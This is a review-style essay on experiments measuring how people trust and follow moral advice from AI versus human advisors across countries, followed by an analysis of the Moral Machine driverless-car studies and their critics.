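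*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) measured how much advice changes people's answers to the footbridge dilemma. In May 2023, the researchers recruited 1,269 people from an American online panel. Each participant read a question about whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, along with an answer that ChatGPT had written in December 2022. ChatGPT sometimes recommended the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it then, so the researchers had real examples of both.

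Some participants saw ChatGPT's supporting argument, and others saw only the recommendation. Some knew that ChatGPT had written the advice, while others believed it came from an unnamed "moral advisor". Participants then said whether it was right to push the stranger off the bridge.

| Percentage who thought pushing was right | After advice to push | After advice not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
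| ChatGPT, with argument | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77 | 23 | 54 |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78 | 19 | 59 |

These effects are very large for a few lines of text. Krügel and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sources, but they tested advice to push and advice not to push separately, which makes a modest overall difference easy to miss. ChatGPT's advice had the smaller effect both with and without an argument. It also had the smaller effect in their earlier experiment, at 38 points compared with 55 for the moral advisor. Knowing that advice comes from an AI may therefore weaken its effect somewhat, but clearly doesn't eliminate it.

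Participants saw ChatGPT as having little moral authority, rating it 2.28 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.91 for the moral advisor. Yet those who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible than those who followed the same advice from the moral advisor did. Krügel and colleagues think people follow any advice that gets them out of a painful choice and justify it to themselves afterwards, telling themselves the advice was plausible if they can't point to the advisor's authority.

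A simpler possibility is that people who follow an advisor they don't respect are likely to be the ones who found the advice convincing. Krügel and colleagues reply that random assignment makes this unlikely, but random assignment only makes the full groups comparable, not the people in each group who chose to follow the advice.

### Does utilitarian advice move people less?

The American experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show directly which kind of advice had more effect. But it is hard to believe that the utilitarian advice had no effect. If it had none, about 70% of the participants must have favoured pushing already, compared with 39% in the random American sample mentioned earlier. If 39% is roughly right for these participants too, ChatGPT's advice to push, which came with an argument, moved answers by 31 percentage points, and its advice not to push moved them by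 12.

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg in Germany, found nearly the opposite. In the first of its four experiments, 1,168 German-speaking participants, most of them students at the university, worked through nine dilemmas. One group received advice labelled as ChatGPT's, another received the same advice labelled as a human expert's, and a control group received none. For each dilemma, the advice was randomly either rule-based or utilitarian and came with a short explanation. Wolff dropped one dilemma from the analysis because nearly everyone gave the same answer.

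Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect on people's choices, whether it came from the AI or the human. In a typical dilemma, about 42% of people chose the rule-based option without advice, compared with 42% after utilitarian advice from the AI and 44% after utilitarian advice from the human. Rule-based advice raised that share to 56% or 57%, increasing the odds of a rule-based choice by 75% when it came from the AI and by 78% when it came from the human.

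In a later experiment in the dissertation, participants made a decision, read advice, and then decided again. Many switched when the advice went against their first choice, and in sacrificial dilemmas, those who had first chosen the utilitarian option were especially likely to switch. Wolff also ran an experiment on everyday conflicts between self-interest and other people's interests, where advice in both directions influenced decisions. The resistance to utilitarian advice may therefore be specific to advice that recommends harming someone.

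Wolff suggests that explaining utilitarian advice backfires because the explanation draws attention to the harm. Krügel and colleagues tested a similar idea and found that 70% of people favoured pushing when ChatGPT advised it with an argument, compared with 77% when it gave no argument. Chance could easily produce this difference, and even if the difference is real, it is far too small to explain the conflict between the two studies.

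Other differences in design probably matter more:

- Krügel and colleagues gave each person one clear recommendation about one dilemma. Wolff gave each person nine in a row, phrased as cautious suggestions, from an advisor who kept switching between moral principles. People may stop listening to an advisor like that.
- Two of the eight dilemmas in Wolff's analysis weren't moral at all. One was about whether to take a train or a bus.
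- The American analysis left out anyone who couldn't correctly recall the advice and its source. This removed inattentive people, who would have made the advice look weaker.

The overall rates of following advice fit this account. Participants in the German experiment acted in line with the AI's advice 55% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if they had ignored it. In the American experiment, between 70% and 77% gave the answer that ChatGPT recommended. Weaker advice leaves less room for any effect to show. But in the German experiment, rule-based advice had an effect and utilitarian advice didn't, so people probably resist utilitarian advice to some extent as well. Americans and Germans might also respond differently, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

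The two studies' results differ on utilitarian advice but agree on the extra machine penalty. This penalty can be calculated for influence in the same way as for trust, where influence is the number of percentage points by which advice moves answers in the direction it recommends. In the German experiment, the AI's influence was about 14 points for rule-based advice and about half a point for utilitarian advice, while the human's was about 14 points and −2 points. The penalty was therefore roughly −3 points, which means that giving utilitarian advice reduced the AI's influence slightly less than the human's.

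The missing control group doesn't prevent the same calculation for the American experiment. Call the unknown percentage who would favour pushing without advice *b*. With an argument, ChatGPT's rule-based advice moved answers by *b* − 27 points and its utilitarian advice by 70 − *b*. For the moral advisor, the figures are *b* − 18 and 75 − *b*. The penalty is then:

(2*b* − 97) − (2*b* − 93) = −4

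The unknown baseline cancels out. The same calculation for advice without an argument gives −3. All three results slightly favour the AI, but they are small enough to be chance. People don't seem to resist utilitarian advice more because an AI gives it.

### Do the reasons matter?

If people take advice without being persuaded by the argument, an assistant could shift their moral views just by stating a conclusion. Landes and colleagues tested this in their third experiment, with 663 people in the UK. Participants judged an everyday dilemma, such as the laptop case described earlier, and then talked to an AI about other problems. The AI then advised them to take the selfish option, and they judged the dilemma again.

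One group saw sensible reasons for the advice, and another saw only a recommendation padded out with a restatement of the facts. A third group saw absurd reasons, including the claim that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for too little.

A recommendation without reasons influenced people as much as one with sensible reasons. Across those two groups, answers moved about eight points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. When the reasons were absurd, answers moved about seven points the other way. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. They interpret the results to mean that people check whether advice seems good enough and lean towards it if nothing looks obviously wrong.

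Participants didn't recognize this influence. They mostly said the AI hadn't affected their answer, and they rejected the idea that its recommendation alone was a reason to change their minds. Users who are asked whether they rely on AI for moral guidance are therefore likely to underestimate how much they do.

These dilemmas were again about self-interest, but the American footbridge results suggest that a bare utilitarian recommendation can also work, at least in one survey.

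### Choosing an advisor before seeing the advice

In all of these experiments, people receive advice they didn't ask for. Outside a survey, people first have to decide to consult an AI, and distrust may matter much more at that point.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared preferences before and after people saw the advice. They took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write replies in Appiah's style. They showed five of the dilemmas to each of 642 people recruited through Prolific.

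One group saw no advice and preferred to hear from an AI like ChatGPT rather than a human expert in 27% of cases. A second group saw a reply from each, labelled by source, and chose the AI's as more useful in 47% of cases. A third group saw the replies without labels and chose the AI's in 54% of cases.

Part of the rise from 27% to 47% may be due to the different questions, because the first group said whom they would prefer to hear from and the second said which reply was more useful. The comparison between the second and third groups doesn't have this problem. The share choosing the AI's reply fell by seven percentage points when the sources were named, which suggests a much smaller aversion to AI advice than the first group's answers do. Meincke and colleagues didn't separate utilitarian from rule-based advice, so their results concern moral advice in general.

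In four of the 20 dilemmas, the AI became less popular once people had seen its reply. These were relatively unemotional cases, such as whether to move beach gear that someone had left unattended. Appiah had told the reader what to do, while the AI's reply was more abstract. The researchers picked out these four cases afterwards, so they are only weak evidence that people may be disappointed when an assistant discusses a problem without answering it.

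### Why trust and influence come apart

These results suggest that people's general opinion of an AI probably affects whether they ask for its advice, but that once they have the advice, they respond mainly to what it recommends. This would explain how people can call an AI a poor moral authority, prefer a human adviser when given the choice, and still shift their answers when the AI tells them what to do.

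The most striking example is the AI described earlier that gave useless answers. People lost a great deal of trust in it but didn't apply what they had learned about it to a later piece of advice that looked normal.

The claim that AI and human advice have equal influence is less well supported. Landes and colleagues had only 189 participants in their experiment labelling the same text as coming from ChatGPT or a philosopher. The direction of the advice shifted answers by about 13 points on the 100-point scale. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 11 points on the difference between the two labels, so the experiment could have missed a much weaker influence from the AI. Wolff provides better evidence, with a far larger sample and almost identical effects for rule-based advice from AI and humans. The American results are consistent with human advice being modestly more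 influential.

Changing an answer in a survey also has no real consequences. The dilemmas, such as those about an uncle waiting for a laptop or smothering a baby, were hypothetical. In real life, people might return to their first judgment, or ask a friend, before acting on an AI's advice. None of these experiments followed people long enough to find out whether the change lasted.

The studies also cover few countries. Myers and Everett recruited only in the UK, as did Landes and colleagues. Krügel and colleagues recruited in the United States, and participants in Wolff's first experiment came mainly from one German university. Meincke and colleagues don't say in their article which country their Prolific participants came from. Landes and colleagues suggest that AI advice may be more persuasive in countries where people view AI more positively. Their results make that uncertain, since a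 large difference in trust between the helpful and useless AIs had no detectable effect on how much people's judgments shifted. The 12-country study mentioned earlier is a better guide to differences between countries, because people in every country answered the same questions about AI and human advisors.

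## Does the response to AI moral advice differ between countries?

The British experiments found that people trusted an adviser less if it was an AI and, separately, if it recommended certain killings. A much larger study in 12 countries appears to have found both effects. Smaller comparisons show that people in some countries trust AI more than people in others do. None of this research has yet shown that the further loss of trust when an AI gives utilitarian advice is greater in one country than in another.

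### The 12-country study

The study's 6,896 participants responded to utilitarian or rule-based advice from human and AI moral advisors. They generally trusted the human advisors more, "particularly when the advice reflects utilitarian principles", according to *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, a short summary of the research. Participants still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was rule-based.

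The summary doesn't name the countries or break down the results by country, so the average could hide large differences between them. For example, if people in nine countries trusted human advisors half a point more than AI ones, and people in the other three trusted AI advisors a quarter of a point more, the overall result would still favour humans by about 0.3 points.

The phrase about utilitarian principles is also ambiguous. Taken literally, it means that people's preference for human advisors was stronger when the advice was utilitarian. That would be an extra machine penalty, as rearranging the earlier formula shows:

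(human utilitarian − AI utilitarian) − (human rule-based − AI rule-based)

But Myers and Everett used very similar wording in their abstract to describe two losses of trust that didn't compound each other. The wording in the summary may mean the same thing, and the British results make that reading at least as likely.

The 12-country study had a better chance of finding a small extra penalty, if there is one. It had nearly seven times as many participants as the first British experiment, so with a similar design, its margin of error on the average penalty would be about 40% as large. But if the sample was split evenly, each country had only about 575 participants, and the margin of error on the difference between two countries' penalties would be almost twice that of the British estimate. So even the full results might reveal only large differences between particular countries.

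The finding about influence resembles Wolff's, in which rule-based advice changed people's choices and utilitarian advice hardly did. This makes it less likely that only German students resist utilitarian advice. However, if most participants already favoured the sacrifice, rule-based advice could change more people's answers than utilitarian advice could. The summary also doesn't compare the influence of AI advice with that of human advice, so the resistance may have nothing to do with the advice coming from an AI.

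### Drone operators in India and the OECD

Agrawal and colleagues compared 351 people from OECD countries, nearly three quarters of them in Europe, with 302 people from India. Participants operated a drone system in a simulation, either rescuing people or defending against terrorists. For each decision, they had 30 seconds to choose among three options. A human expert assisted them with half of the decisions and an AI with the other half. In some versions the expert only gave advice, and in others the expert made the decision and the participant could overrule it.

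The options trade off the number of people helped against the chance of helping anyone. In a hypothetical example, one option might offer a 30% chance of saving ten people and another a 90% chance of saving two. The first saves more people on average (3 compared with 1.8), but the second is three times as likely to save somebody. Choosing either means weighing outcomes, not keeping to a moral rule at the cost of a better outcome, so the study can't measure an extra machine penalty. It does show how two populations treat an AI's advice in a game about saving lives.

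Agrawal and colleagues separated capacity trust, the belief that an expert is reliable and capable, from moral trust, the belief that an expert is sincere and ethical. The table, calculated from the published regression results, shows how much more participants trusted the human than the AI. A negative number means they trusted the AI more.

| Human rating minus AI rating | OECD | India |
|---|---|---|
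| Capacity trust | −0.52 | +0.24 |
| Moral trust | +0.63 | +0.65 |

The two groups disagreed about which expert was more capable, but both had more moral trust in the human, by almost the same amount. This is a good reason not to infer attitudes to AI moral advice from general trust in AI. A survey question that combined trust in an expert's ability with moral trust would have found a difference between the groups, which readers could easily have mistaken for a difference in moral trust.

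The moral trust result is less certain than the table suggests, because the article is inconsistent. Its text describes a larger gap between the human and AI experts among OECD participants, but the statistical test found no reliable difference. The text also reports that Indian participants gave both experts lower moral trust ratings, while the regression implies that their ratings were higher for both.

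Even the clear differences between groups were small compared with the differences within each group. Group membership explained about 3% of the variation in capacity trust in the AI and less than 1% of the variation in overall trust.

The groups differed much more on responsibility. On a scale from 1 to 7, Indian participants rated the AI's responsibility for the outcome at about 4.5, compared with 2.6 among OECD participants. They also rated the responsibility of the people who programmed and sold the AI over a point higher than OECD participants did. Both groups still rated their own responsibility at nearly 6. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people in a more collectivist society spread responsibility across everyone who contributed to an outcome, perhaps including the machine. If this carries over to moral advice, a company whose assistant recommends a harmful trade-off might get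 more of the blame in India, even from people who trusted the advice.

Neither group's choices matched the human's recommendations more often than the AI's. This could mean that both groups relied equally on AI and human advice, or that they ignored both. The experts recommended only two of the three options, so someone choosing between those two at random would match the advice half of the time. In the defence scenario, OECD participants' choices matched the AI's advice about 51% of the time at first and 64% by the end, while Indian participants stayed close to half throughout. The OECD participants may have learned to rely on the experts while the Indian participants didn't, but the pattern was the same for human and AI experts.

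The Indian participants were also ten years older on average, mostly men, and far more likely to have studied mathematics, and they were recruited through a different website. The differences in trust largely remained after controlling for the measured characteristics. The Indian participants also scored almost a point higher on utilitarianism, and people with higher scores trusted the experts more. Agrawal and colleagues didn't report whether this link was stronger for the AI than for the human.

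### General trust in China and the United States

Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, asked 289 people in China and 288 in the United States to rate how much they trusted various people and two kinds of AI, from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 5 (very trustworthy).

| Average trust | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Family and close friends | 4.53 | 4.37 |
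| AI with a physical form, such as robots | 4.05 | 3.46 |
| AI software, such as chatbots | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| Ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Strangers | 2.34 | 2.29 |

Participants in both China and the United States trusted AI less than their family and close friends but more than strangers. The Chinese participants trusted both kinds of AI about 0.6 points more than the Americans did. This probably wasn't because they gave higher ratings in general, since the two groups rated ordinary friends and strangers almost identically.

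This difference is larger than the one Agrawal and colleagues found between India and the OECD. With equal numbers from each country, it would account for about 10% of the variation in trust in AI software. Trust also varied more among the Americans, and many in the sample trusted AI as much as the average Chinese participant did.

But trusting AI in general is different from trusting its moral advice. The instructions gave robotic vacuum cleaners, drones and smart speakers as examples of AI with a physical form, and chatbots and Siri as examples of software. Someone could trust these products without wanting moral advice from them. Americans trusted AI software about a point more than strangers, yet in the British experiments people trusted an unknown human advisor more than an AI one. The difference in country might explain this, but it's more likely that people expect different things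 from a moral advisor than from a stranger in the street or a voice assistant.

The difference between China and the United States therefore doesn't show whether Chinese users would more readily accept utilitarian advice from an AI. In the 42-country study, Chinese participants were among the least willing to make the sacrifice themselves, so a country could easily have both greater trust in AI and greater resistance to utilitarian advice.

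An online survey of 316 people in the UK and 323 in Arab Gulf states measured ethical concern about AI, but not attitudes to AI advice. Its four scenarios varied in how critical the task was and how much of it the AI automated. In both places, people who saw greater risks were more concerned. In the more critical scenarios, this link was weaker in both groups among people who expected the AI to bring positive changes. The differences between the groups were modest. People in both places seem willing to weigh an AI's benefits against its risks when judging its use, but they could still dislike an AI that weighs one person's life against another's.

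### Blaming machines that make the choice

Research on AI that makes moral decisions comes closer to measuring an extra penalty outside Britain, because some experiments vary both who decides and what they choose. But these experiments measure blame or moral judgment instead of trust, and nobody in them receives advice.

In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), Yuyan Zhang and colleagues reported three experiments with 626 people in China. In the switch dilemma, participants judged an AI's behavior more immoral and more blameworthy than a human's, whether or not the agent sacrificed one person to save others. In the footbridge dilemma, they judged pushing the person worse than not pushing, whether the agent was an AI or a human. The results followed the same pattern in the third experiment, which used both dilemmas.

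These Chinese participants judged machines more harshly than humans in one dilemma and judged making the sacrifice more harshly in the other, but they didn't judge machines more harshly than humans specifically for making the sacrifice. This is much like the British result. People in China trust AI more than Americans do, but Chinese participants still judged an AI more harshly than a human who did the same thing, which again shows that general trust is a poor guide to moral judgment.

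*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found that people in both Japan and the United States blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. If anything, this is the reverse of blaming machines more than humans for making the sacrifice.

The Japanese result is more surprising, because Japan is among the countries in Asia where people are least willing to sacrifice one person to save several. We might have expected people there to be especially forgiving of a robot that refuses. Apparently, people can be reluctant to endorse a sacrifice themselves and still blame a robot more than a human for refusing to make it. Developers therefore can't learn what people want from an AI assistant just by asking them what they would do themselves.

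People's responses to robots that make moral decisions may be a poor guide to their responses to AI advisors here, because a user can still act after an advisor recommends against it. If a robot refuses to act, several people die and there is nobody else to blame.

### Can culture explain the differences?

Researchers have proposed several cultural reasons why people in some countries view machines more favourably. Most of these would raise or lower trust in AI whatever it recommends, so they wouldn't change the extra machine penalty.

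One idea is that Americans mostly see AI as a tool they should control, while people in China are more open to a social connection with it. Zhang, Jing and Gu interpret their results this way, at least for robots. Among their Chinese participants, those who were generally inclined to trust others also trusted robots more. They found no such link among the Americans.

That contrast may come from the questionnaire. In the American sample, answers to the four questions measuring the inclination to trust were only weakly related to each other, with a reliability of 0.26, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. A measure that noisy could easily miss a real link. In the simpler ratings, people in both countries who trusted their friends and family more also tended to trust AI more.

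The contrast is even weaker for chatbots, the kind of AI most people would ask for moral advice. In both countries, Zhang and colleagues found a link between trust in AI software and willingness to take financial risks, which they take as a sign that people see the AI as a tool.

Even if the idea is right, it mainly predicts that people in China will be warmer towards AI, and its implications for the extra penalty are unclear. People who see an AI as a social partner might judge it as they would a person, which would make the penalty about zero. People who see it as a tool might be appalled that a tool recommends killing someone, or they might think that tools are meant to calculate outcomes.

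**Spirit in objects.** A popular explanation for Japanese attitudes to robots is that Shinto and Buddhist traditions allow objects to have a spirit, while in Western traditions only humans have minds. Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts fairly clearly how the extra penalty should vary. If people distrust utilitarian advice from a machine because they think it can't feel anything for the victim, the penalty should be smaller where people more readily believe that machines have an inner life.

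The robot experiments don't support this, because Japanese and American participants blamed robots in similar ways. But they are a weak test, because comparing two countries doesn't show what each participant believed about spirits, and neither country showed a penalty that such beliefs could have reduced. A better test would measure each participant's beliefs and check whether they predict how people react to an AI that recommends a sacrifice.

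More religious Americans are more open to moral advice from AI, which might suggest that people in more religious countries are too. Zheng and colleagues found that seeing AI as a moral authority accounted for only part of the link among Americans.

But a pattern among people in one country needn't hold between countries. China is much less religious than the United States by most measures, yet the Chinese participants trusted AI more. Religious people may also respond differently to the two parts of utilitarianism. If they care more about rules against killing, they should trust any advisor less for recommending instrumental harm. But people who accept impartial beneficence tend to be more religious, so advice to help strangers might lower religious people's trust in an advisor less than other people's. Both predictions apply to human and AI advisors alike, so neither implies that trust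 would fall further when the advisor is an AI.

Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which people from more corrupt countries more strongly preferred algorithms to human decision-makers. Someone used to officials who take bribes might well prefer a machine that can't be bribed. This would raise trust in AI relative to humans, but mostly for decisions that officials make, since a friend advising someone about a sick parent has little opportunity for corruption.

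In both China and the US, the participants who trusted other people least also trusted AI least, so the data don't suggest that trust in AI comes from a broader disappointment with people. Relational mobility, or how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones, could have a more specific effect. Where relationships are hard to replace, human advisors might lose more trust for endorsing a utilitarian sacrifice while AI advisors lose no more than they do elsewhere, which would make the extra penalty for AI smaller.

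**Familiarity.** People who use AI more may be more comfortable with it. In the drone study, participants who felt more comfortable with technology trusted the experts more, including the human expert, so the measure may partly have picked up a general tendency to give high ratings. The Indian sample felt more comfortable with technology than the OECD sample, but controlling for this didn't remove the differences between the samples.

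Experience of good advice seems to matter more than comfort with technology. Meincke and colleagues asked 187 people, including business students and a panel of scholars and clergy, to compare GPT-4's ethical advice with the *New York Times* columnist's. They rated the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's when they had to choose. In the later experiment, people's preferences changed after they saw the AI's replies. Together, these results suggest that some reluctance comes from not knowing what the AI's advice is like. If so, countries could differ less in how willing people are to *ask* an AI as more people use assistants.

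Familiarity might affect the extra penalty in the opposite direction. Participants in the British experiments may have applied no extra penalty to AI advisors because they expected AI to be utilitarian. People who use AI assistants often will have learned what assistants actually recommend. If those recommendations are usually cautious or rule-based, utilitarian advice would surprise regular users more than people who know AI mainly from films. The extra penalty could then be largest in countries where people use AI most, even if people there trust AI more overall. Researchers could test this by asking participants in each country, before showing them any advice, how often they use assistants and what they expect an assistant to recommend.

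## What do the driverless car studies show about countries?

Experiments on robots that make moral decisions have covered few countries, but there is much more international evidence on driverless cars. In every country with enough data, people usually want a car to save more lives rather than fewer, and countries differ mainly in how strong this preference is. But surveys in the United States, China and Japan suggest that many people who approve of a car that minimizes deaths would rather not buy one.

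### What visitors to the Moral Machine saw

The Moral Machine website, which also hosted the trolley problems described earlier, opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions that more than two million visitors from 233 countries and territories made in ten languages.

Each visitor saw pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had suddenly failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, and each option would kill a different group of one to five characters. In one example, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the man, woman and boy in the car. The visitor answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes.

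A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six factors, with two dilemmas for each:

- more characters or fewer
- humans or pets
- younger people or older people
- women or men
- fit people or large people
- people of higher or lower social status, such as an executive or a homeless person

For each dilemma, the site also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. It could generate about 26 million different dilemmas, so visitors almost never saw the same one twice.

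In the dilemmas about numbers, the larger group contained the same characters as the smaller one, plus up to four others. If the smaller group was a man and a doctor, the larger might be a man, a doctor and a girl. Dislike of someone in the smaller group therefore can't explain why visitors saved the larger one.

### How the researchers measured each preference

For each factor, Awad and colleagues subtracted one probability from another. The effect of age, for example, is:

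(probability of sparing the younger group) − (probability of sparing the older group)

Worldwide, the difference between the two probabilities was 0.49. Visitors had to spare exactly one of the two groups, so the probabilities add up to 1, which means visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. A difference of zero would mean an even split.

The calculation works because the site varied the other factors at random, so their effects cancel out on average. For example, younger groups were as likely as older ones to be in the car rather than in its path. Because passengers can't jaywalk, the researchers measured the effect of crossing illegally only among pedestrians, and they compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without crossing signals.

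The effect doesn't measure how many people hold a preference. An effect of 0.49 could mean that three quarters of visitors always saved the young and the rest always saved the old, or that every visitor saved the young in about three quarters of the dilemmas.

### Stronger and weaker versions of the same preferences

The three strongest preferences worldwide were for saving humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors cared much less about whether the car swerved. They chose the outcome in which it stayed on course about 53% of the time, an effect of 0.06.

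The table gives approximate ranges for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, read from a chart by Awad and colleagues. The last column converts each effect into a percentage in the same way as for age.

| Group spared | National effects | Percentage of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65 to 85 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 to 80 |
| Younger over older | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 to 80 |
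| Legal over illegal crossers | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63 to 73 |
| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60 to 75 |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50 to 65 |

Visitors from every country preferred to save more lives, though the strength of this preference varied. Even in the countries where it was weakest, visitors spared the larger group about 70% of the time. Countries came close to having opposite preferences only where the preference was weaker overall, such as the one for saving women, which was near zero in some countries.

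If equal numbers of choices came from a country at 70% and a country at 80%, the difference between the countries would account for only about 1% of the variation in choices. The equivalent figure for Chinese and Vietnamese answers to the footbridge dilemma was about 12%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of the variation in Moral Machine choices comes from differences between the dilemmas.

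Differences in how strongly people hold the same preferences can change what they want a car to do when those preferences conflict. Suppose a car must hit either two children or three pensioners. People in two countries could agree that a car should save the young and that it should save more people, but disagree about this case because they weigh age and numbers differently.

Personal characteristics didn't reverse the preferences either. Almost 493,000 visitors answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. When Awad and colleagues compared groups on each characteristic, such as men with women, both groups had preferences in the same direction on all nine factors.

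### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries by how similar their nine preferences were. A computer started with each country on its own and repeatedly merged the most similar ones. This produced three large clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other East Asian countries, along with mainly Muslim countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
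- The Southern cluster contains Latin American countries, France, and some territories with historical links to France.

The preferences for saving the young and for saving people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for saving women and fit people, and a weaker one for saving humans over pets. All three clusters had a similar, moderate preference for saving pedestrians crossing legally.

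The clusters can make countries look more different than they are. Before grouping the countries, the researchers rescaled each of the nine preferences by how much it varied between countries, which gave them all equal weight. But national effects spanned a range of about 0.4 for saving humans over pets and only about 0.1 for staying on course. Two countries could therefore look far apart on staying on course when their participants' choices differed by only a few percentage points.

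The group labels are also approximate. In a finer division into nine groups, Vietnam is in the same group as the United States and Britain, and Brazil is in the same group as Poland and Russia. On a widely used map of world cultures, only about 59% of countries belonged to the most common cultural zone in their group, though that is far better than random grouping would achieve. Language doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since similar clusters appeared in the choices visitors made from the pictures, without opening the written description.

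The preference for keeping the car on course was weak everywhere, but stronger in the Western cluster than in the Eastern one. This fits poorly with the trolley studies, in which Chinese and Japanese participants were among the least willing in Asia to have a man flip the switch, a result that might suggest a general reluctance to intervene. People who don't want a bystander to intervene may see nothing wrong with a car swerving, perhaps because someone has to program the car to do one thing or the other.

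### What predicts a country's preferences

Across 87 countries, visitors from more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives (correlation 0.50) and for saving the young (0.43). Awad and colleagues suggest that individualistic cultures emphasize the value of each person, while collectivist ones emphasize respect for older people.

The individualism scores come largely from surveys of IBM employees, and the earlier criticism of collectivism questionnaires is a reason to be cautious about what such scores measure. Even if the scores are sound, visitors in all 130 countries tended to save more people, so the correlation doesn't mean that people in collectivist countries want cars to save fewer.

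Visitors from countries with a stronger rule of law, which the World Bank scores partly on the quality of courts and police, tended to have a stronger preference for saving people who were crossing legally (a correlation of 0.30 across 122 countries). This is presumably because people in countries with weaker institutions see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it. The rule of law was also weakly correlated with the preference for saving more lives (0.23).

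In more unequal countries, visitors had a stronger preference for saving people of higher status (a correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries). Living with inequality may have shaped this preference. But Awad and colleagues also point out that richer people were probably overrepresented among visitors, especially in unequal countries. Some may have been saving people like themselves.

### Who used the website

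Visitors chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries' populations. Those who answered the personal questions were mostly male, young and college-educated, as in the trolley study on the same website.

Awad and colleagues tested how much this mattered in the United States by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, so that the sample matched census data on age, gender, income and education. The strongest preferences hardly changed, and only the weak preference for saving pedestrians over passengers changed much. This is reassuring, but the weighting assumes, for example, that older women who visited the website think like those who didn't. The researchers also didn't repeat the test for the other 129 countries, where internet users may be less typical.

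Small samples are another problem, since the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. If 101 people each completed one session, they would make only about 202 choices in the dilemmas about numbers. The percentage sparing the larger group would then have a margin of error of about six points in either direction. The full range across countries is only about ten points, so some of it is probably due to chance.

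### Did the forced choice create the preferences?

Visitors to the Moral Machine couldn't say that a car should ignore someone's age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this made people appear to want cars to value lives unequally. They point out that someone forced to choose between killing black people and killing white people might reveal a racial bias without wanting cars to discriminate by race.

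They tested this with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples designed to resemble each country's population. Some participants had to say which of two groups a car should kill. Others could also choose to treat the two groups equally.

When participants had to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, and their answers to the other questions also resembled the Moral Machine results. When they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did so for men and women, and about 80% did so for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

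In a published reply, the Moral Machine researchers objected to the wording because the first two options specified whom the car would kill, while the third specified only that it would treat lives equally. They suggested that fewer people would choose the same policy if it were described as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

Bigman and Gray had anticipated the objection and ran a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study on half of the questions, so the wording probably matters, although the two studies also recruited participants in different ways. Still, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender, and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status. However, 53.1% preferred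 the car to save people who were crossing the road legally over people who were crossing illegally.

In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered personal features. The result is limited evidence about age because the second car considered age, gender and status together. Someone who wanted to favor children but not the rich had good reason to reject it.

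The reply also included new data from the Moral Machine. After the dilemmas, visitors could adjust nine sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. Among the 585,531 people who used them, equal treatment was the most common answer for gender, fitness and social status. It was not the most common answer for age, and most of these visitors still leaned towards saving the young. However, each slider started at the site's estimate of the visitor's preference from their earlier choices. People often adjust too little from a suggested starting point, so this may have made the preference for the young look stronger.

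The two sides therefore disagree mainly about age. Both find that people want cars to save more lives, and this preference matters most for moral trade-offs. Neither side shows whether the clusters would still differ over age if people could choose equal treatment, because Bigman and Gray studied two countries in the same cluster and the reply combined the slider answers from all countries.

### Approving of a car without wanting to buy it

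In the Moral Machine, people judged what a car should do to other people. Before it opened, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans about cars that might sacrifice their own passengers. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* reports their six online surveys, each with 182 to 451 participants.

In the first survey, 76% said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, which varied the number of pedestrians, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number who could be saved.

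In the third, participants imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. They still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral. But on a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would minimize deaths was 19, compared with 50 for one that would protect its passengers at all costs.

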